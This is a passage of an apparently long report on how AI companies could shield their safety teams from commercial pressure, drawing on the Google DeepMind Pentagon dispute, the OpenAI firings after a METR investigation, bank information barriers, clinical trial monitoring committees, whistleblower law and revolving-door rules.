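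Turner expected Google to give way, so he wrote a 25-page alternative proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis. Experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees did the first review, and the senior staff never replied. In a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner added that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign. Google signed in April, reportedly with even fewer restrictions than OpenAI had accepted. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says Google never announced the agreement internally.

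Turner had also tried to use the kind of leverage that Hodson described in 2019. Dean had publicly opposed autonomous weapons and had signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, and Turner thought Google needed to keep him. Over lunch, he tried to persuade Dean to threaten to resign. Turner guesses from the weakness of the final terms that Dean never made the threat. The Pentagon agreement stood, although Turner left on 9 June and several other employees publicly gave it as their reason for resigning, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

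This account comes from one side of the dispute, and Google may have had reasons that Turner didn't hear. Turner lists the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms whatever Google did, and he concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The government's treatment of Anthropic had also shown that refusal had serious consequences, and promises that rest on reputation are most likely to fail under that kind of pressure. Even so, the episode is unusually good evidence about the value of having a say inside the company, because the lab's founders had asked for a guarantee on this subject before they sold the company and the chief executive had signed a pledge about it. Turner saw no binding concession to the employees who had objected.

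The case concerns how a model is used, rather than a safety team's finding that the model is dangerous. Executives might give more weight to a test result than to an ethical objection, especially if the result pointed to harm that Google would have to pay for. But both go to the same executives and depend on them for an answer. Turner concluded that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and "review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved", and eventually laws.

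### Moving the AI Responsibility team

In August 2026, two months after Turner left, Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the lab and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In a memo quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* (2026), Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI.

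Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London were shocked, and that some wondered whether he would keep real influence or whether Google was moving power to its headquarters in California. As Alphabet's chief scientist, he may have better access to the directors than before. But he no longer runs the organisation that builds the models, so a safeguard that depended on his running it has weakened.

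Later that month Google told staff that it would move DeepMind's AI Responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo, said staff had warned managers that the move would make the team less independent and narrow its view of what the Gemini teams were building. Managers turned down requests from some staff to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported a related concern that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats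 in new models. The move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This argument has some merit, because evaluators who no longer report to the head of the lab have less reason to fear that a bad result will annoy the person who sets their pay and wants the launch. A central team can also apply one standard to products that several divisions build.

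The new managers also have an interest in what the team finds, though. The global affairs department argues Google's case to governments, and a finding that a Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon would be awkward for people who are telling legislators that the company has such risks under control. The team may also be less able to examine the models than before, depending on whether its members still see unfinished models, sit in on the Gemini teams' discussions and get enough computing power for their tests. An assurance from Google on any of these would be a behavioural measure, which the company could later withdraw.

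The team lacked the kind of protection the hospitals had in 2018, when DeepMind said it needed their consent to transfer a contract. Team members could complain to their managers, ask for another job or resign.

Google had moved similar staff in the opposite direction not long before. In April 2024, *Building for our AI future* (2024) announced that Responsible AI teams from Google's research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Those were not necessarily the same people who left in 2026, and a company may have good reasons to reorganise twice. But less than two and a half years later, staff said they were afraid of losing almost exactly the closeness to model development that Google had given as its reason for the 2024 move.

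## Information barriers and what passes through them

Information barriers usually limit what people can see. A bank that lends to a company learns its secrets and may also trade its shares, so banks keep their lenders and traders apart. An AI company that copied this arrangement for its safety team would cut the evaluators off from the evidence they need. The staff who objected to leaving Google DeepMind in 2026 feared seeing too little of the models they had to judge.

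### How banks build a barrier

Since 1988, US law has required brokerage firms to keep written procedures against the misuse of inside information. Most firms use the same basic measures. *Protecting Firm and Client Information MNPI and Client Confidentiality* (2020), a guide from the securities industry's trade group, SIFMA, lists them as staff training, reviews of trading, physical barriers and formal procedures for bringing someone "over the wall".

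A firm first separates its private side, which includes the merger advisers who handle clients' secrets, from its public side, which includes the traders. Suppose a client tells the advisers that it plans to buy a rival. The advisers notify the control room, a compliance group that can see both sides. The control room puts the two companies on a watch list that the traders can't see and checks the firm's trades in their shares. It may later move the companies to a restricted list, which openly bans such trades. It starts with the hidden list because traders could infer from a sudden ban that something was about to happen.

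If the advisers need a trader's opinion on the price, a compliance officer approves and logs the contact, and the trader cannot trade those shares until the news is public. The officer sits in on some conversations. The two sides work on separate locked floors, and only named members of the deal team can open the separate file systems.

When the SEC, the US securities regulator, reviewed firms' information barriers in 1990, it found no two alike. Some firms controlled information tightly from the centre, while others did little or no follow-up.

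### Why a safety team needs a different design

A bank's information barrier is mainly meant to keep facts from people who could profit from them. A safety team's barrier has to let technical evidence in and findings out, while shielding the testers from commercial pressure.

| What moves | A workable rule | How a company could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical evidence, from developers to evaluators | Evaluators have standing access to models, training records and engineers, and the company logs every refusal | Deliver the model late, or supply a version that differs from the one it will release |
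| Findings, from evaluators to directors and outside assessors | Reports go out unedited on a fixed date. A security reviewer may remove dangerous details but keeps the original | Hold the report in review, or send directors a summary that someone else wrote |
| Commercial pressure, from executives and product staff to evaluators | Product staff may correct facts in writing, but may not discuss revenue or rivals until the team has filed its conclusion | Make casual remarks, or hint at a promotion |

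Engineers often give evaluators evidence and put pressure on them in the same conversation. An engineer might tell an evaluator that a model succeeded at a hacking test only because someone had set up the test badly. That could be true and important, but an engineer who wanted the launch to go ahead would say the same thing. A bank can forbid the equivalent conversation between its traders and lenders because the traders have no legitimate need for the lenders' secrets. Evaluators who can't talk to engineers, however, will make avoidable mistakes. The company could instead require the engineer to object in writing and the evaluator to reply, and send the objection and reply to the directors with the finding.

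Evaluators also need to know part of the commercial plan. A model offered to 200 vetted customers poses a different danger from one that anybody can use, so the team has to know who will use it, with which tools and behind which safeguards. It doesn't need the sales forecast. The launch date is harder to handle because the team needs it to plan tests but will feel pressure to meet it. A minimum testing period, counted from the day the team receives the final model, would help, though no barrier can keep evaluators from knowing that their employer wants to launch.

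Information leaving the safety team needs some limits too. A report that explains how a model helped design a pathogen shouldn't go to the whole company. But that doesn't justify hiding the conclusion from directors, who can learn that a model crossed a danger threshold without seeing the method.

### How much leaks in banks

The SEC's *Staff Summary Report on Examinations of Information Barriers* (2012) covered 19 brokerage firms. According to a summary by the law firm Proskauer, examiners found that private-side and public-side staff often talked informally and kept no record, so nobody could trace a leak. Some private offices had glass walls that let outsiders see the information inside. Some firms checked who had emailed whom without reading the messages, and some didn't monitor chat rooms.

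The most serious gap probably involved senior executives. Some firms classed them as "above the wall", and they received inside information without any record or monitoring, even though many of them also managed sales and trading. The consulting firm McKinsey had a similar arrangement, according to A&O Shearman's account of an SEC case. Partners who knew about clients' unannounced results and planned bankruptcies also sat on a committee of McKinsey's investment arm, where they could see its holdings and strategy. The investment arm's policies allowed this, and the arm had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in companies McKinsey was advising.

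EU law lets a bank trade a borrower's shares while its lending staff hold inside information about the borrower, provided that effective barriers keep the information from its traders. Weak controls don't prove that anyone traded on inside information, so *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2026) looked for evidence of such trading by combining two sets of German supervisory records, one of bank loans and one of every trade that banks made. The records covered 47 banks, 618 listed companies and about 168 million trades surrounding 39,994 corporate events between 2012 and 2017.

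Haselmann and colleagues compared a company's major lenders (its main lender and any bank that supplied at least a quarter of its loans) with other banks. They looked closely at unscheduled news, such as profit warnings, because skilled traders would struggle to predict it. They counted how often a bank traded in the right direction in the two weeks before the news and then reversed the trade afterwards, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. For unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2%, the other banks did this 25.8% of the time, and the major lenders did it 6.2 percentage points more often.

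Although that difference is modest, each lending relationship brought a bank an average of about €400,000 in extra trading profit per quarter. A lending bank had 11 such borrowers on average, which makes about €4.4 million a quarter. The banks made roughly nothing from trading other shares.

Haselmann and colleagues tested in several ways whether banks trade their borrowers' shares well simply because they lend to companies they already understand. The advantage disappeared when the loan relationship ended, although expertise should last longer than that. They also examined events, such as mergers, that involved a borrower and a second company the bank didn't lend to. Around these events, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to make a well-timed trade in the second company's shares, but it showed no special skill around that company's other news.

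The evidence for a leak is indirect, because nobody observed a lender talking to a trader. Some leaks may also have been unintentional. Banking rules require a central risk department that sees both loans and trades and so sits above the wall. If the department learns that a borrower is about to announce good news, and the trading desk has bet against that borrower, it may lower the desk's limit without explaining why, and the desk can guess the reason. Lending banks tended to close such bets before good news, which is consistent with this explanation. Other patterns looked deliberate. The banks built up well-timed positions through many small trades, and their advantage disappeared for news that moved prices by more than 10%, the range in which the German supervisor brought almost all its insider-trading cases.

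Germany had also tried a form of legal separation. A 2013 law gave banks with large trading operations until July 2016 to move their proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after. This is a weak test because the law had wide exemptions. But the law also kept risk management central, so the same department could still see everything.

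Other studies of the same problem partly disagree. *Institutional stock trading on loan market information* (Ivashina and Sun, 2011) examined investors who traded shares while also holding company loans, which gave them private information about the borrowers. According to Haselmann and colleagues' summary, these investors earned unusually good returns around major changes to the loans. The summary also covers a 2012 study by Griffin and colleagues, which used detailed trading data and found little sign that investment banks' clients or market-making desks traded on the banks' knowledge of takeovers. Barriers may therefore work better in some parts of finance than in others.

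An AI company's chief executive resembles the bank's risk department. The chief executive knows what a launch is worth, may hear the evaluators' early results, and controls their time and staff. If the chief executive shortens a test after hearing that it is going badly, the evaluators will infer the commercial pressure even if nobody mentions revenue. Researchers could detect the banks' leaks because supervisors keep a record of every trade. An AI company could create a comparable record by saving each dated draft of a safety report and logging the evaluators' contacts. An auditor could then check whether conclusions tended to soften after contact with the product team.

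### The monitoring committees in clinical trials

Drug companies rely on a barrier that is reputed to work much better. In many large trials, patients, doctors and the company don't know who is getting the drug, so the company appoints a data monitoring committee, usually of outside doctors and statisticians, to watch for harm. A separate statistician prepares the results for each treatment group. Company representatives can attend the open part of a meeting and discuss matters such as recruitment, but they leave before the committee looks at the results. Afterwards the company normally gets only a recommendation to continue, change or stop the trial.

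In December 2006 a committee whose members Pfizer had appointed and paid advised the company to stop a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent about $800 million. In the trial, 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. The committee could only make a recommendation, but Pfizer immediately ended the trial and abandoned the drug, days after its chief executive had praised it to investors.

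The arrangement works partly because the committee only has to judge whether the results so far justify stopping or changing this trial. The rules are also fixed before anyone sees the results, so a company that disliked the answer couldn't easily claim that the committee had invented its standard. For example, a common rule for stopping early because a drug appears to work uses five equally spaced checks. Stopping at the first check requires a result that chance alone would produce about five times in a million. By the last check, the threshold has relaxed to a result that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time.

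The rest of the pressure comes from the regulator, whose approval the company needs to sell the drug. The regulator may distrust a trial if company staff looked at the results early or ignored a warning about deaths. A committee can also complain to government bodies. In March 2021 the committee for AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial thought the company had announced outdated figures, and wrote to both AstraZeneca and federal health agencies. One agency published the concern within hours, and AstraZeneca soon lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79% to 76%.

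An AI safety team has a broader question to answer, because it must judge what a model might do when millions of people use it or when it acts alone. Its company can revise the danger thresholds, and no US statute requires a regulator to approve a release. A company could still use the method for narrower decisions. Before training ended, it could agree on a set of hacking tests and a score above which it would not release the model, then have people outside the product line see the results first. Such a committee would miss any danger the tests didn't cover, so it could only supplement a team that is free to investigate.

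### Two verdicts on a firewall

A US court and the customers of an AI company reached opposite conclusions, three years apart, about whether to trust a firewall. Both cases concerned commercial data rather than safety findings.

UnitedHealth owns the largest commercial health insurer in the United States and Optum, which sells services to rival insurers. In 2021 it agreed to pay about $13 billion for Change Healthcare, whose network carried more than half of all US commercial medical claims. Change had the right to use the data in about half of the claims it carried. The Justice Department sued in February 2022, arguing that Optum would pass rivals' secrets to UnitedHealth's insurer. Three months later UnitedHealth issued a firewall policy for the deal. The policy banned disclosing or using outside customers' sensitive data to benefit UnitedHealth units that competed with them, limited access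 to employees who needed the data for their jobs, and kept the data separate in the company's electronic systems.

In *United States of America et al v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated et al*, Judge Nichols (2022) let the purchase go ahead. He accepted that UnitedHealth had some incentive to misuse the data but found stronger incentives to protect it. Optum earned about $63 billion a year from outside customers, who might leave if they stopped trusting it. Its contracts required it to protect their data and typically let insurers audit how it did so. An antitrust firewall had been in place since 2007, and the government hadn't shown any breaches. When the government objected that UnitedHealth could repeal its policies, Nichols called this "theoretically true" but saw no reason to expect it.

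In terms of the owner's calculation, Nichols thought that R, the value of trust, was far larger than anything UnitedHealth could gain by breaking its promise. The government's economist had focused on q, the chance of discovery, and argued that customers would stay because they would never know about misuse. Nichols rejected this as speculation. The record had no evidence of hidden misuse, but a successful secret breach would leave little evidence. The government also had to prove that harm was likely, and Nichols's ruling that it failed to do so doesn't establish that the firewall would hold.

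ProPublica drew attention to contrary evidence. Before the deal, consultants at McKinsey had told UnitedHealth that Change's data could help its insurer design benefits, and UnitedHealth's deal team repeated the idea to the chief executive. In an older case that didn't feature in the trial, New York's attorney general found in 2008 that a UnitedHealth data unit, Ingenix, had let insurers manipulate a database used to set payments to patients, and that UnitedHealth had taken part. UnitedHealth agreed to hand the database to an independent nonprofit. AIS Health's *DOJ to Test UnitedHealth’s ‘Firewall’ With Antitrust Probe* (2024) reported a new Justice Department investigation into how the insurer dealt with the medical providers that Optum had bought.

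Scale AI's customers didn't wait for evidence of a breach before deciding to leave. Scale prepared training data for several leading AI developers, so its staff could see what they were trying to teach their models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work while keeping a seat on Scale's board. Scale promised to remain independent and protect customers' data. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with it that year but now planned to leave. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, but said it had started winding down the work before the deal.

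The customers had an easier decision than the judge. They didn't have to prove anything, they could buy the same service elsewhere, and a mistaken suspicion would do them little harm. UnitedHealth also had 15 years of written policy, whereas Scale, whose founder now worked for the customers' competitor, was asking them to trust a new arrangement. Traders in Germany seem to have reasoned as Google did. Haselmann and colleagues found that lending banks got worse prices on borrowers' shares in private trades, where the other side knew the bank's identity, than on anonymous exchanges.

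These cases offer only limited reassurance about AI safety teams. Google could learn of a possible conflict from a press release and withdraw its business. But if an AI company suppresses a finding, most of the people at risk aren't its customers and have no contract to cancel. The incentives also differ, since UnitedHealth and Meta might have gained by obtaining information, while an AI company may gain by withholding it.

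### What safety researchers may tell outsiders

AI companies use publication review, confidentiality rules and the power to dismiss staff to control what information gets out. In a well-known dispute in December 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers too late. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and asked some researchers to strike a more positive tone.

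The paper came out anyway in 2021, partly because Gebru had co-authors outside Google. Review can be more effective when it only delays a paper. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers and several layers of approval. Researchers told the newspaper that the lab had become reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. One said the lab had blocked a paper on a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked security research and said it told other companies about flaws before publishing. A company may reasonably delay a paper to protect its inventions or to give engineers time to fix a flaw. But when the same managers also protect the company's reputation, outsiders can't tell why a paper was delayed.

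OpenAI's staff have faced stronger sanctions. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported the April 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the company's Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Around the same time Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI and said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

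A larger dispute followed the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI let Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, examine internal records of the incident. METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had worked on the investigation.

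Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that they gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni, who worked on the same problem across companies, was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

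Wang's case didn't involve METR. According to Financial Express, she wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email inbox. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

The three then sent a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, including the SSC. They wrote that Korbak had acted within OpenAI's norms while the company was still making up its policies for an unprecedented investigation. They also said Balesni had kept his managers informed, had support from some executives and directors, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

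OpenAI disagreed. Its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They declined to describe the breach because they generally keep employment matters private. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quoted an early Wall Street Journal report that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, although OpenAI said the misconduct went further. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, said that later Journal reporting traced the firings to a leak investigation. The researchers denied leaking to the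 press.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts on the public evidence. OpenAI may know of a serious breach that it can't fairly describe. Or it may have used a vague rule against people whose warnings had become inconvenient, in which case it would have issued much the same statement. In November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, which is evidence that it won't abandon outside assessment. But its remaining staff still have reason to be careful. If Korbak could lose his job over conversations that his job required, a colleague may decide to tell an assessor only what a lawyer has approved.

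A bank would have handled the contact with METR as a wall crossing. OpenAI could have written down what Korbak was allowed to share, had a compliance officer log each exchange, and given the SSC the power to rule on a suspected breach before anyone lost their job. This would have protected both Korbak and OpenAI's secrets. It would also have made it harder to fire someone on a pretext, since the company would have had to point to an entry in the log. The officer would need to answer to the SSC rather than to the executives under investigation, or those executives could also use the log to watch the researchers.

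### What whistleblower law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these researchers legal protection. It forbids the developers of the most capable models from punishing employees who report either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own requirements, such as the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem.

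Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That rule matters most when there are competing explanations for the dismissal, because the company has to produce evidence in court and can't just assert a breach of trust.

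SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors, outside assessors and ordinary product engineers. An engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect reports to METR or to newspapers, so Korbak's conversations with METR probably would not have been protected, though his warnings to his own managers might have been. He would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, and a gradual loss of the ability to monitor models may be too general to qualify.

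SB 53 also does not make a company act on a report. An evaluator could follow every step and keep their job, and the company could still release the model on schedule. An evaluator who loses their job may wait years for a judgment, and by then the company will have released several newer models.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, was written to cover contractors as well as employees. Anthropic has circulated a different federal proposal, a draft bill that, according to Wiblin, would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and would override most of California's law. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws. If Congress passed the draft as Wiblin described it, employees in California might keep their right to report breaches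 of the state's safety rules but have few such rules left.

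## Limits on secondments, dual roles and rehiring

A company can log every document that leaves its safety team, but people also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Suppose an engineer who trains models joins the safety team on a six-month secondment. She will want to stay on good terms with the manager she will return to, and she will go back knowing which tests the safety team runs and what score would delay a launch. Her colleagues could then train the next model to pass those tests without making it safer. But she also brings knowledge that the evaluators need. She knows which shortcuts the developers took, and people who have never trained a large model may not think to ask about them.

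A permanent move creates milder versions of the same problems. An evaluator may still feel loyal to former colleagues or hope that the company they are evaluating will hire them. Rules on staff movement therefore have to cover past and future jobs as well as present ones.

### How European grid companies separate their staff

Some European energy groups own both power stations and the high-voltage grid that rival power stations depend on. Such a group could hold rivals back, for instance by delaying the lines they need. EU law lets some of these groups keep their grids if a legally separate company within the group runs the grid. Articles 46 to 50 of *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) set out how separate the staff must be.

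The grid company must employ its own staff. The directive bans leasing staff in either direction between it and the rest of the group, which rules out secondments. It also can't share offices, IT or security access systems with the group, and it must use a different auditor. The waiting periods depend on seniority.

| Who | Before joining the grid company | While working there | After leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
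| A majority of the managers | Three years without a position, interest or business relationship in the group | No other position in the group and no financial interest in it | Four years without a position, interest or business relationship in the group |
| The remaining managers | Six months without a management role or other relevant activity in the group | The same | Four years |
| Staff who report directly to top executives about the network | Three years for a majority | The same | Four years |
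| Other employees | No waiting period | The same | No waiting period |

The wait after leaving is longer than the wait before joining, and it applies to every manager. This makes sense if the hope of a future job sways people more than loyalty to an old one. An ordinary engineer can resign from one of the group's power stations and start at the grid company a week later, but must give up any shares in the group and can't be on loan from it.

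The group keeps more influence at the top, where a supervisory body that includes its representatives appoints the managers and sets their pay. The three-year and four-year rules have to cover only one fewer than half of that body's members, so on a body of ten, six could come straight from the group. As a check, the regulator has three weeks to object to a manager's appointment if it doubts the person's independence, or to an early dismissal if it doubts the reasons. A dismissed manager can also appeal to the regulator.

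Each grid company also has a compliance officer, whom the supervisory body can appoint or dismiss only with the regulator's approval. The officer can enter the company's offices unannounced, see all relevant data and attend any management meeting. The officer must report substantial breaches to the regulator and is subject to the same waiting periods as managers.

If an AI company copied these rules, most of its safety managers would need to have spent three years away from the rest of the company, and none could take a product job there for four years after leaving the safety team. Those periods suit a slow-changing industry like electricity, where someone who left three years ago still understands power stations. AI changes faster, and someone who left a lab in December 2023 has never worked on a model like today's.

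### What happens when bank examiners change sides

US law has a shorter and narrower rule for bank examiners. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the federal government's online rulebook, a senior examiner can't accept pay from a bank as an employee, officer, director or consultant for one year after leaving the Federal Reserve. The rule applies only to those who served as the bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at the Federal Reserve. It also covers companies that control the bank, but the examiner could join a competitor immediately. If an examiner breaks the rule, the regulator must begin proceedings that can end in an order of removal and prohibition, according to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005).

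In 2016 the Fed extended the restriction to more kinds of senior staff, including deputies and the leaders of supervisory teams, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Extends Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2016). A later Fed letter, summarised in RegAlert's *SR 21-13*, requires an independent review of an examiner's work papers if the examiner joins a bank they supervised within twelve months of leaving. An AI company could copy this with little effort by having someone reread a departing evaluator's last few assessments. Evaluators could still move, but those who planned to would have less to gain from a lenient report.

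Researchers disagree about whether the prospect of a bank job makes examiners lenient. One theory is that examiners trade leniency for jobs. The other, which economists call regulatory schooling, is that banks hire examiners who understand complicated rules, so ambitious examiners have a reason to learn the rules well and enforce them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense. That fits the schooling theory better, because examiners who traded leniency for jobs should leave mostly when enforcement is slack. But statewide job moves reveal little about whether any one examiner favored a future employer.

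Investors seem to value former regulators. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* examined executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015. A firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced hiring a former regulator. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such rise. Both theories predict this, since favours and expertise are each worth money to a bank.

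*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) provides better evidence that future jobs matter to regulators, using payroll data on 22 million US federal employees. Certain limits on later work apply only to employees whose base salary is above a threshold. Salaries bunched just below it, especially in agencies with broad regulatory powers, which suggests that some regulators gave up pay to avoid the limits. Drexel LeBow's summary of the research, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door*, reports estimates that removing all the limits would make agencies almost 3% more lenient, while tightening them would reduce the supply of workers to the public sector by only 0.14%.

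That second estimate bears on the common objection that waiting periods will make good people refuse the job. Amit Seru, one of the economists behind the schooling study, told PBS that locking the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that already struggle to keep staff. A paper described by the Legal History Blog (2023) gives him some support, finding that early US bank supervisors recruited capable people at low pay by offering the prospect of a banking career. The estimate and Seru's view are compatible if most federal workers barely notice the limits while a few specialists care about them a lot, and AI evaluators are more like those specialists.

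Movement in the other direction, from the industry to the regulator, also carries risks. *The Reverse Revolving Door* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2023) studied appointments to the boards of Europe's national bank supervisors. Share prices rose when former bankers joined, and the researchers thought investors were mainly reacting to the banks' closeness to their supervisor. Before the euro area moved to a single supervisor, banks had less capital and grew faster in countries with former finance executives on these boards. This is a correlation, and countries that already wanted lighter supervision may have been more likely to appoint bankers. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that regulators' favouritism towards a former employer fades with time, which supports keeping new arrivals off their old company's cases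 for a while.

An examiner who never changes jobs can also grow too close to a bank. The US government's audit office found in 2024 that the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, didn't require some of its case managers to rotate between assignments. The office warned that this could compromise their independence, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

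### Who moves between AI labs, evaluators and government

AI safety has far fewer specialists than banking, and they change employers often. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left for Anthropic in May 2024. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, later worked for the US government's AI safety institute and now sits on OpenAI's SSC. The centre's evaluation team became METR in 2023 under Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reported that METR's staff also include former employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

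These moves became a political issue in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed METR as an outside evaluator for AI companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

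METR's reply deals with money, but part of the criticism was about personal relationships. An evaluator might go easy on a friend at Anthropic without receiving anything. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses any that remain in its assessments. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it can't remove the friendship. However, METR's staff have ties to several competing labs, which makes a systematic bias towards Anthropic less likely. Former insiders may also be better than strangers at noticing what a company has left out.

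Sacks had made a similar complaint about government staff in March, while still at the White House. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, quoted him as saying that AI staff from the Biden administration had gone to work for Anthropic. US law mostly permits such moves. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that the main restrictions are on former officials trying to influence their former colleagues. An official who tested a lab's models could therefore usually take a job there, but might not be able to lobby former colleagues on its behalf.

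In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This resembles a secondment, except that METR remains their employer. Anthropic encouraged its own staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compared the arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and those teams rotate. METR could also rotate its people, for example by replacing two of the six every six months. Once that cycle was running, nobody would stay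 longer than 18 months, and four of the six would always have at least six months' experience at Anthropic.

### What evaluators have published about staff movement

Published rules for AI evaluators deal mostly with money, secrecy and disclosure, and waiting periods like those for grid managers or bank examiners are hard to find. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, commits in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) to keeping anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. The norms don't mention former or future employers.

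Confidentiality rules can limit the information people take with them when they move. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A colleague outside that group who left for a rival lab would have less to tell, though the rule wouldn't change that person's loyalties.

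Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, called for cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They accepted that a long wait might be too restrictive because so few people have the skills. In that case, they suggested, someone who had recently left a lab could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while someone else led it. They noted that a firm could get round this by appointing a lead auditor in name only and letting the subcontractor do the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would make that arrangement riskier for them.

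### Marc Warner's two jobs

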